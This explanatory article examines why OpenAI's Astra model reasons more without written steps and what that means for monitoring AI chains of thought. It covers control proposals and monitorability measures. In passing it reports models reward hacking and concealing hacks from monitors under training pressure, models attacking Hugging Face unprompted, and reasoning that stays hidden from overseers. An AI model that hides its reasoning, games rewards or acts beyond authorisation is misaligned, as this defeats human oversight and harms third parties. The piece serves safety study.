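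Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pachocki didn't say whether its performance improved because of size, data or design. His explanation is also compatible with looping, because a looped model can be better at predicting text. In the *SMELT* experiments, looped models needed less training compute than standard ones to predict text equally well.

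OpenAI's other statements about architecture concern monitorability and controllability, not the number of steps Astra can do in one pass. Monitorability is how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour, and Korbak attributed the drop in it to greater intelligence and not to "architecture changes". Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* takes that phrase as almost certainly a reference to recurrent depth. Controllability is how well a model follows instructions about what its written reasoning should look like. In the system card, OpenAI says it is quite confident that the changes in controllability "are not differentially due to any architectural changes". The system card reports Astra's single-pass ability as a finding and doesn't give a cause for it.

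If pretraining is the cause, most of the improvement should be present before reinforcement learning begins. It should also be broad and include better recall of facts. Astra's gains are broad.

The size of these gains is harder to explain as ordinary progress. Mowshowitz would have expected a model with Astra's general ability to have a no-CoT time horizon of five to nine minutes on competition maths, but the UK AI Security Institute measured 30.9 minutes. He accepts that greater ability explains a large part of the change in Astra but calls the rest "dark matter". His range is a guess rather than a forecast from a model, so it is weak evidence. OpenAI's models have also made sudden jumps before, such as GPT-5.5's on nested arithmetic, and nobody has shown that this one needed a new architecture.

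Subramani rejects intelligence as an explanation because it doesn't specify a mechanism. He adds that a model could become more intelligent and still do the extra reasoning in writing.

Results from earlier models give that second point some support. Claude Opus 4.5 was better than Opus 4 at maths without written steps but worse at chaining facts, so the two abilities don't always improve together. A complete explanation has to account for fact chaining specifically. Pretraining could improve it through faster lookups or extra copies of facts in later layers, but OpenAI hasn't published evidence of either in Astra.

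### Looping

Subramani now leans towards looping as the explanation, even if it adds no more depth than Pachocki's limit allows. He suggests that looping could help by giving the model several chances to retrieve facts stored in its early layers, and by letting it send back far more information than one written token holds.

Only the first advantage, the chance to go back for a fact, would favour a looped model over an ordinary model of the same depth, so Subramani's case depends mainly on it. The second is an advantage over writing out steps, but ordinary layers have it too.

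His own results are easier to explain than the rise in time horizons. He estimates that Astra's limit in hops is a little less than double Sol's. A doubling of depth could explain this, because Astra could then do that many hops without using fewer layers for each one, but OpenAI has not said whether Astra is deeper than Sol. The ninefold rise in the maths horizon can't be compared directly with the rise in hops, because the horizon is measured in human minutes rather than chain length.

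Looping also predicts which tasks should improve. It adds no parameters, so it should do more for reasoning than for remembered knowledge. Since some of GPT-5.5's scores left little room for improvement, it is fairer to compare how far Astra reduced the errors. These percentages follow from the scores in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*:

| Test | What it mostly needs | Reduction in errors from GPT-5.5 to Astra |
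|---|---|---|
| Lookup chains | Following links | 100% |
| Sally-Anne questions | Tracking who knows what | 98% |
| GPQA Diamond | Advanced science and reasoning | 69% |
| Chess puzzles | Looking ahead | 67% |
| Tower of London | Planning moves | 52% |
| A-level exams, multiple choice | School knowledge and reasoning | 42% |
| Puzzle Baron | Logical deduction | 33% |
| Crosswords | Recall and wordplay | 12% |
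| KenKen | Arithmetic and backtracking | 12% |
| Sudoku | Backtracking | 8% |

The top of the table and the crossword row fit looping well. Saunshi and colleagues likewise found that small looped models were strongest at following chains of variable assignments and weakest at answering from memory. GPQA Diamond fits less well, because its questions require advanced scientific knowledge, yet Astra's errors fell as much there as in chess. GPT-5.5 may have already known the science but been unable to combine it in one pass, though the scores alone can't show that.

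Sudoku doesn't rule out looping, because twice the depth would help only if the puzzles needed slightly more steps than GPT-5.5 could manage. If they needed ten times as many, both models would mostly fail. The uneven gains are compatible with looping but don't favour it much over better pretraining, because any explanation that adds a few steps per pass predicts them. The gains also reflect everything that changed between GPT-5.5 and Astra, including whatever OpenAI changed for GPT-5.6.

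Raschka thinks looping helps a bit and that The Information overestimates its contribution. The best public estimate of looping's general value supports his view. The formula from Schwethelm and colleagues equates running a block of layers twice with having about 1.4 times as many parameters. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes a comment that applies this to a frontier model, calculating that a looped model with 7.25 trillion parameters would perform like an ordinary model with 10 trillion. That gain is useful but doesn't obviously explain a ninefold longer horizon, even if the formula understates how much loops help reasoning.

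### Training data rich in multi-step questions

Raschka credits Astra's general performance mostly to improved training recipes and data, and doesn't single out multi-step questions. But the small-model experiments give good reason to suspect that recipes and data also contributed to the jump on those questions, because small networks could usually combine only facts that had already appeared in chains during training.

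A lab could add such material deliberately by taking an earlier model's written reasoning, deleting some of the steps, and pretraining the new model on the rest. This would be a much larger version of the internalisation that Deng and colleagues tried with GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Such material could also get into the training data unplanned, since a record of a model working with software tools can contain many actions in a row with no reasoning written between them. OpenAI hasn't said that it trained Astra in either way.

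If data caused the jump, Astra should be able to combine familiar facts in ways it has never seen, but should still struggle to combine two facts that it has only seen separately. Subramani's questions can't test the second prediction, because Belgrade's airport, the Danube and Einstein's birthplace appear in a great many documents, often together with related facts.

Astra's training may also have included questions of the same form. Four of the seven prompts in Subramani's main table end by turning a number into the element with that atomic number. Greenblatt used the same step in tests he published in January 2026. Astra's training data run to April 30, according to alexcloudstar, so they could include his examples or imitations of them. Training on those wouldn't supply the answers to Subramani's questions, but it might teach a model to use atomic numbers as a step in multi-step questions.

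A better test would be to fine-tune Astra on pairs of invented facts, with the two facts in separate documents, and then ask it to combine them, as Balesni and colleagues did with GPT-4o. Customers can't run this test because OpenAI doesn't offer fine-tuning for Astra.

The pattern of gains does little to show whether training data explains the jump. Data could explain almost any pattern, because a model should improve most at the tasks its developer trained it on. Without knowing what OpenAI put into the training set, nobody can predict which tests Astra should do well on.

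### Reinforcement learning

Korbak has given the most specific public statement about what changed during Astra's training. He said he had spent several weeks looking for the cause of the increase in controllability. So far, he and his colleagues had found that controllability rose during reinforcement learning, which it hadn't done in previous models, and that it correlated strongly with no-CoT ability across a few generations of models.

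The increase is large. The tests give a model a question and an instruction about its reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters. OpenAI found that when the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra obeyed the instruction in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%.

One example suggests why this might go together with single-pass reasoning. OpenAI asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse", and told each model to think about anything except the question. In their reasoning, Sol and GPT-5.5 discussed the instruction and then the likely answer. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, and still answered correctly. A model can fill its reasoning with irrelevant text and still answer correctly only if it doesn't need that space to find the answer.

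It is tempting to conclude that reinforcement learning also produced the jump in single-pass reasoning, but Korbak didn't say so. He reported that controllability rose during reinforcement learning. The link to no-CoT ability comes from comparing finished models, of which there are only a few, and almost every ability rises from one generation to the next. At least two accounts fit what he said:

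- Reinforcement learning taught Astra to do more steps internally, and this made its written reasoning easier to control.
- Astra could already do the steps after pretraining, and reinforcement learning only taught it to take advantage of that.

No-CoT scores would rise along with controllability during reinforcement learning in the first case and stay roughly flat in the second. The monitoring section of the system card doesn't give those scores at different points in training.

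Results from earlier models also make reinforcement learning an incomplete explanation. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study of previous frontier models, found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability. Mowshowitz points out that an OpenAI paper from March 2026 found that it lowered controllability. If it had the opposite effect on Astra, then either the method or the model it started from must have been different.

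One possible difference is pressure to write less. Pachocki says that OpenAI tries not to supervise the reasoning itself, and the system card reports no significant direct grading of it. But Mowshowitz notes that pressure can be indirect. If OpenAI rewards models for solving problems at low effort settings, for example, training would favour any step that a model can do without writing. In earlier experiments, however, length penalties often removed steps that small models still needed. A much larger model might have more capacity to do those steps without writing them.

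Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, so it should help most with code and maths. Astra improved a lot in these areas, for example from 54% to 79% on competitive programming problems, but its score on open-ended strategy questions rose more, from 36% to 85%. This is only a rough check, because both tests allow longer answers, which may contain some visible working.

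### Contamination

When Subramani first heard of Astra's half-hour horizon, he suspected that OpenAI had trained the model on the test problems. This was reasonable because the problems come from old contests and the UK AI Security Institute had raised the same possibility.

A contaminated model should do well on old questions and badly on new ones. Astra did well on questions that Subramani wrote months after its training cutoff, so he no longer strongly suspects contamination. He also left the answers and the correct reasoning out of the version he posted on the forum LessWrong, so that future models would be less likely to learn them.

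The maths results contain two further signs that Astra isn't just recalling memorised answers. First, its success rate falls as the problems get longer, clearly enough that *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* could fit a time horizon to the results. Opus 4.5 showed no such pattern on the contest papers that Greenblatt discarded as contaminated. Second, filler tokens improved Astra's results, and they would help little if it had memorised the answers.

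Subramani's questions show that contamination can't be the whole explanation, but it could still explain part of the maths score. If some of the problems were in Astra's training data and it worked out only the others, its true horizon would be shorter than the institute's figure. Subramani's questions don't show how much shorter, because they test chains of facts, not competition maths.

### Comparisons that would separate the causes

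Most of the five explanations could be true together, and tests of the finished model have trouble separating them. Controlled comparisons would do better:

| Comparison | Result that would point to a cause |
|---|---|
| Two models with the same data, compute and total depth, only one of them looped | If the looped model is better at chained facts, reusing layers helps by itself |
| Astra before and after reinforcement learning | If no-CoT scores barely change, the cause lies in pretraining, its data or the architecture |
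| Astra with fewer loops at run time | If chained facts suffer much more than single facts, Astra uses its loops to make hops |
| Two models pretrained with and without extra multi-step examples | If only the first can chain facts well, data are the main cause |
| Old contest problems and new ones of equal difficulty | If Astra does much worse on the new ones, contamination inflated its score |

The second comparison would be the easiest for OpenAI. It already has versions of Astra from different stages of reinforcement learning, which it used to track controllability, and would only have to run a no-CoT test on them. *Monitoring Monitorability* set a precedent by comparing earlier models across both reinforcement learning and pretraining size.

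Running Astra with fewer loops would also take little compute, but the result could be misleading. Astra might do badly only because, like Ouro, it had never learned to stop early. To rule that out, OpenAI would have to retrain Astra briefly at each loop count, unless the company had varied the count during training, as Geiping and colleagues did with Huginn. Greenblatt has asked, conversely, whether Astra has a "dial" that OpenAI could turn up to get much more depth, perhaps after a little fine-tuning. If it does, scores at several settings would show how much each loop adds.

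Training two large models that differ only in whether they use looping would give the clearest answer about its effect, and would also be the most expensive test. *SMELT* is the closest public comparison, but its looped and standard models also differed in depth.

A lab that tested its looped model at only one stage of training could also overestimate or underestimate the architecture's effect. Raschka describes an August 2026 paper on the "full-bandwidth transformer", which feeds the final vector of one token into the computation for the next. A base model of this kind with a billion parameters wrote shorter reasoning on a set of maths problems and was at least as accurate. After further training to follow instructions, its reasoning was no longer shorter.

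Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* asks AI companies to say what evidence would convince them that a new architecture doesn't make their models harder to monitor. For a looped model, a convincing answer would probably have to include a matched comparison of this kind.

Pachocki's essay, the system card's account of monitoring, and the analyses by Raschka, Mowshowitz and Subramani report none of these comparisons for Astra. Outsiders could write new contest problems and test Astra on them, but the other four comparisons require access to its weights or the means to train models of similar size. OpenAI may already have some of the results, since Korbak had spent weeks on the question by September.

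## Late 2026: why labs may want more single-pass reasoning, and what holds them back

Whatever caused Astra's jump, labs have a commercial reason to want more single-pass reasoning, because a model that writes less before it answers can be cheaper to run.

### What a shorter answer saves

To produce one token, a model performs roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each active parameter, meaning each parameter it uses on that token. So:

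operations per answer ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens written

Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters writes 4,000 tokens, nearly all of them reasoning, to solve a problem. A model four times as large costs four times as much per token, so it is cheaper only if it needs less than a quarter of the tokens:

| Active parameters | Tokens written | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 4,000 | 800 trillion |
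| 400 billion | 2,000 | 1,600 trillion |
| 400 billion | 1,000 | 800 trillion |
| 400 billion | 500 | 400 trillion |
| 400 billion | 10 | 8 trillion |

In the last row, the large model answers immediately, at a hundredth of the cost of the small model's written solution. But even Astra often fails to chain six facts without writing out steps. For hard problems, a more realistic goal is therefore the 500-token row, where the model does several steps in each pass and writes out the rest.

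Reading the prompt also costs four times as much with the larger model. If reading a token cost as much as writing one, a 1,000-token prompt would lower the break-even point from 1,000 written tokens to 250, and with a prompt of more than about 1,300 tokens the larger model could never be cheaper. In practice, reading a token costs less than writing one, because the hardware can process the whole prompt in parallel. OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens that Astra reads and $50 per million that it writes. If its costs differ by the same factor of five, which they may not, the break-even point with a 1,000-token prompt is 850 written tokens.

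In practice, a larger model may not save enough tokens to offset the extra compute it uses per token. According to Raschka, GPT-5.6 Luna needs about 80% more tokens than the larger Sol for similar performance. Sol then uses less compute per answer only if it has less than 1.8 times as many active parameters as Luna, and OpenAI doesn't publish either model's parameter count.

The lab also has to pay to train the larger model. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. On 20 trillion tokens, that is 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations for the small model and 4.8 × 10²⁵ for the large one. Both amounts are plausible for a frontier lab. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's chief architect Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations each.

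If the large model writes 500 tokens per answer, it saves 400 trillion operations per answer and must give 90 billion answers to offset the extra training compute. At a billion answers a day, that takes three months. Labs now replace their best models every few months, so saving tokens is unlikely to be the main reason for training a larger model. The ability to solve harder problems is a better reason, with shorter reasoning as an added benefit.

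### Waiting for the answer

Long reasoning also takes time. At 50 tokens per second, 4,000 tokens take 80 seconds. A larger model may write more slowly, but even at half that speed it would finish 500 tokens in 20 seconds. OpenAI offers Astra at up to twice the normal speed for twice the price, which suggests that some customers will pay for speed.

OpenAI reported in its launch announcement for Astra that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a set of tasks that a model carries out by operating a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes per task, so Astra scored higher in about 47% less time.

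These figures can't show how much single-pass reasoning contributed. A model that clicks the right button the first time saves minutes even if it writes just as much reasoning before each click. Astra is also much better at finding things on a screen, scoring 92.7% to Sol's 76.9% on a test of that skill. The times come from simulations, and OpenAI doesn't divide them into reasoning, actions and waiting for programs to respond. To isolate the effect of single-pass reasoning, OpenAI would have to compare the two models on tasks where they took the same actions, and count the reasoning tokens before each one.

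OpenAI also says that Astra finishes tasks 1.9 times as fast as Sol on Mind2Web, a set of website tasks. That figure is even harder to interpret because it includes the effect of an update to Codex, the software through which the model controls the computer.

### Reinforcement learning and the case for loops

Long reasoning takes especially large amounts of compute in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts each problem many times. A million problems with 32 attempts each and 20,000 tokens per attempt come to 640 billion tokens. Cutting the average attempt to 5,000 tokens would reduce that total by three quarters, which gives labs a reason to use length penalties.

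Shorter attempts also make training faster. A lab can run thousands of attempts at the same time, but it can't reward an attempt until that attempt has finished. At 50 tokens per second, an attempt of 20,000 tokens takes nearly seven minutes. A thousand rounds run one after another would take 4.6 days, compared with 1.2 days for attempts of 5,000 tokens. Labs can reduce the wait by starting new attempts before the old ones finish, so the real difference is probably smaller.

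This may also change whether a looped model is worth using. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues that recurrence becomes more practical as a lab spends a larger share of its compute on reinforcement learning and a smaller share on pretraining. Its writer wonders whether OpenAI has reached the point where recurrence is worthwhile.

A simple model shows how there could be such a threshold. Suppose looping doubles the cost of every token but lets the model write 60% fewer tokens in reinforcement learning. Pretraining then costs twice as much, because the lab can't shorten the text the model learns from. Reinforcement learning costs 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 times as much. If *r* is the share of compute that went to reinforcement learning before the change, the total becomes:

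relative cost = 2 × (1 − *r*) + 0.8 × *r*

Total compute rises by 76% at *r* = 20% and falls by 8% at *r* = 90%. Looping saves compute only when *r* is above 83%, which is a high threshold, but a lab could lower it by pretraining with one loop and adding the second only for reinforcement learning. The relative compute would then be 1 − 0.2 × *r*, so looping would save compute at any *r* above zero. This works only if the model can learn to use the second loop late in training, and public looped models differ in how well they perform when the loop count changes.

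The argument is sound but limited. Outsiders can only guess whether it explains OpenAI's choice, because they don't know how OpenAI divides its compute or how many written tokens a loop would save in a model of Astra's size.

News reports have given a simpler and less convincing reason, that looped models save computing power. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…*, writes that they can match standard models with 50% to 90% less, citing studies he doesn't name. *SMELT*, the most careful public comparison, found savings of at most 18% in training compute.

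Kahn also says that hidden reasoning makes it harder to distil a model, that is, to train a cheaper model on its outputs. This can't be a strong motive for OpenAI, which already hides its models' written reasoning from customers. Pachocki says OpenAI hid it mainly to protect it from pressure to look good, and that preventing distillation was a secondary reason.

### The price of keeping reasoning readable

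If a larger model that writes less would save a lab money, the lab has to give up that saving to keep more of the reasoning visible. OpenAI's December 2025 study *Monitoring Monitorability* is the best public attempt to measure this trade-off.

The researchers gave one model, the monitor, the output of another and asked it to detect a specific property, such as whether the second model had cheated on a coding task. They scored the result as:

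monitorability = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 95% of the honest work scores 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. One that guesses at random scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0. The researchers chose this measure because, unlike accuracy, it doesn't change just because one model cheats more often than another. They used 13 evaluations with 24 test environments.

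Monitors that could read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Longer reasoning tended to be easier to monitor. Monitorability was generally quite low when monitors saw only actions or a short chain of thought.

To study model size for *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute ranged over a factor of about 100. It then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same maths, science and coding problems. The researchers tested each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared monitorability between models of equal ability. The paper explains that a larger model does more computation for each token it writes, so more of its reasoning can take place inside the network.

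The results supported this concern. A lab could usually run a smaller model at higher effort instead of a large one at low effort, and get nearly the same ability with reasoning that was easier to monitor. The smaller model needed more compute in total, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". In the example above, the small model with 4,000 tokens would use twice as much compute per answer as the large one with 500.

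OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend, so the size of the tax is uncertain. The tests of ability were also close to what the models had trained on. The researchers left out waiting time, and including it would probably raise the tax, since the smaller model has to write more tokens. A lab can switch to a smaller model that reasons for longer only where that model can do the job, and on the hardest problems the smaller model may fail however long it reasons.

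In the same study, asking a model follow-up questions about what it had just done, and letting the monitor read the model's reasoning as it answered, made misbehaviour easier to detect, especially at low effort. A lab could save these questions for suspicious cases, which might take less compute than having the model reason for longer every time.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra training stage that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its output. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, in one case because training had compressed it, and monitorability improved in all three. This suggests a lab could shorten reasoning and later recover some of the lost monitorability. But the method changes what the model writes, and the model may still be able to solve the problem without writing anything.

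### What overseers would lose

The main case for restraint comes from a joint paper of 2025 by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that written reasoning gives developers a rare chance to notice an intention to misbehave before a model acts on it. They give two reasons why a model might reveal such an intention:

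- It may have to, if the plan takes more dependent steps than fit into one pass.
- It may simply tend to, even on tasks it could do silently.

The first reason gives much stronger protection, but single-pass reasoning weakens it because a model doesn't have to write down the steps it can do internally. Korbak and colleagues warned that fewer tasks would require written reasoning as models became better at reasoning internally, and they recommended testing what models can do in a single forward pass.

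Reading a model's chain of thought never gave complete protection. Korbak and colleagues accept that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning, and that a model can write harmless-looking reasoning while the important part stays hidden. They therefore recommend it as one safeguard among several, and warn against treating clean-looking reasoning as strong evidence of safety.

Monitoring models' chains of thought has already proved useful. Models that exploited flaws in their training tasks have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning. OpenAI said in April 2026 that it was using such monitoring on its frontier models and on the AI agents it runs internally. In July, several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being instructed to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the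 few ways investigators could work out what had happened.

Google has evidence that this information can easily disappear. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon model, which describes a small training run that put pressure on the written reasoning itself. Signs of reward hacking, meaning exploiting the grading instead of doing the task, rose by 26% in the model's solutions, while hacking-related words in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run. In a comparable run without that pressure, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

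This result shows that a lab can lose useful reasoning through a training choice, without changing the architecture or making the model larger. It concerns what the model writes and doesn't show that the model became better at single-pass reasoning.

### What the labs say they intend

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results with each model and consider them when deciding what to train and release. If monitorability fell during training, for example, a lab might release an earlier version of the model. They also asked labs to explain publicly any decision to use an architecture whose reasoning people couldn't read. They didn't ask for an absolute ban, since a method that made models much safer might justify some loss of readability. The paper gives only their personal views, so it doesn't commit the labs that employ them to anything.

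Pachocki is one of those authors, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* soon after Astra's release. Pachocki has since called chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether its alignment methods work, and said that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if necessary. He also hopes to combine written reasoning with monitors that read the network's internal activity.

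OpenAI has followed the recommendation to publish. At launch, it acknowledged that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, partly because Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps, but it released the model anyway. OpenAI said that Astra still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning it needs for complex tasks, and that the company was adding automatic monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions. Pachocki's statement that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's is about OpenAI's current models and isn't a commitment about later ones.

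A lab may also get more single-pass reasoning without aiming for it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* found that models reasoned better without written steps if their base model had lower perplexity, meaning it predicted text better. Some architectural changes also helped. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. Every lab tries to improve text prediction because it makes models better at almost everything. To avoid this side effect, a lab would have to give up some general progress or find a way to improve prediction without also improving single-pass reasoning.

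Later that month, Pachocki proposed that labs agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They wouldn't cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone. Such limits would also restrain single-pass reasoning if perplexity drives it.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's own figures and said he was eager to work on shared measures. But he argued that perplexity misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, his example was GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The two have almost the same perplexity but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general ability.

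That is a serious gap in a limit on overall capability, but it could be an advantage for keeping reasoning readable. o1 gained much of its ability by learning to reason in writing, so a perplexity limit would hold back what models do silently and leave labs free to improve what they do in text. But Kaplan also warns that labs would respond with more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Besides perplexity, he wants labs to track overall ability, the ability to avoid monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

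Anthropic faces the same change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which he says makes it more urgent to monitor the network's internal activity. So Anthropic, like OpenAI, is preparing to depend less on written reasoning. Neither Lindsey nor Kaplan promises to limit how much Claude can do without written reasoning.

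Google's clearest statement is about training. In its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google cited the run that put pressure on written reasoning as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. This policy protects the honesty of written reasoning, but doesn't limit how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down.

### What observers infer

None of these statements describes single-pass reasoning as a goal. Observers infer from the incentives and from reports about Astra's design that labs are pursuing it for profit.

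Some of the strongest reactions came before OpenAI had explained itself. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, wrote on X that OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines, if the report of looping was true. Pachocki's later statement about depth makes that accusation harder to support in the case of Astra itself.

Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, argued that other labs might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard. This fear is reasonable because a lab that keeps accepting the monitorability tax while its competitors stop will have a slower or more expensive product. Looping adds to the temptation to go further because a lab might be able to increase the number of loops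 in a model it has already trained.

A standard would need a numerical limit, and researchers disagree about what it should be. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites a proposal by Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, to count a model as relying mainly on text if it never does more than 100,000 serial operations without passing through readable words. By his count, one pass of GPT-3 takes about 400, so the model could loop 250 times and still qualify. Redwood's formula puts GPT-3's depth at about 8,000, in which case 12 loops would nearly reach the limit. A standard would therefore also have to specify how to count operations.

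Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute thinks such limits would achieve little. Specialists in circuit complexity have told him that a limit on depth has to be very low before it restricts much of what a network can compute. If they are right, a lab could stay within a high depth limit and still lose most of the readable reasoning. Measuring what a model can do without written steps would be a better safeguard.

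*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also asks every frontier lab to publish how its models' no-CoT time horizons change with perplexity, as OpenAI has done. If the relationship holds across labs, it would strengthen the case that no-CoT reasoning comes with better pretraining in general, and would let a lab estimate the loss of oversight before paying for a full training run.

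In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support a perplexity limit but think other ways of slowing development would work better. One of their objections is that labs could game the limit, for example by building a very capable model that never uses the letter "Z" and so predicts ordinary text badly.

The best outside evidence that oversight is getting harder comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government tester with access to models before their release. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported, based on the institute's own tests, that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening. The tests show the direction of change, but not whether a lab wanted it or accepted it in exchange for a better model.
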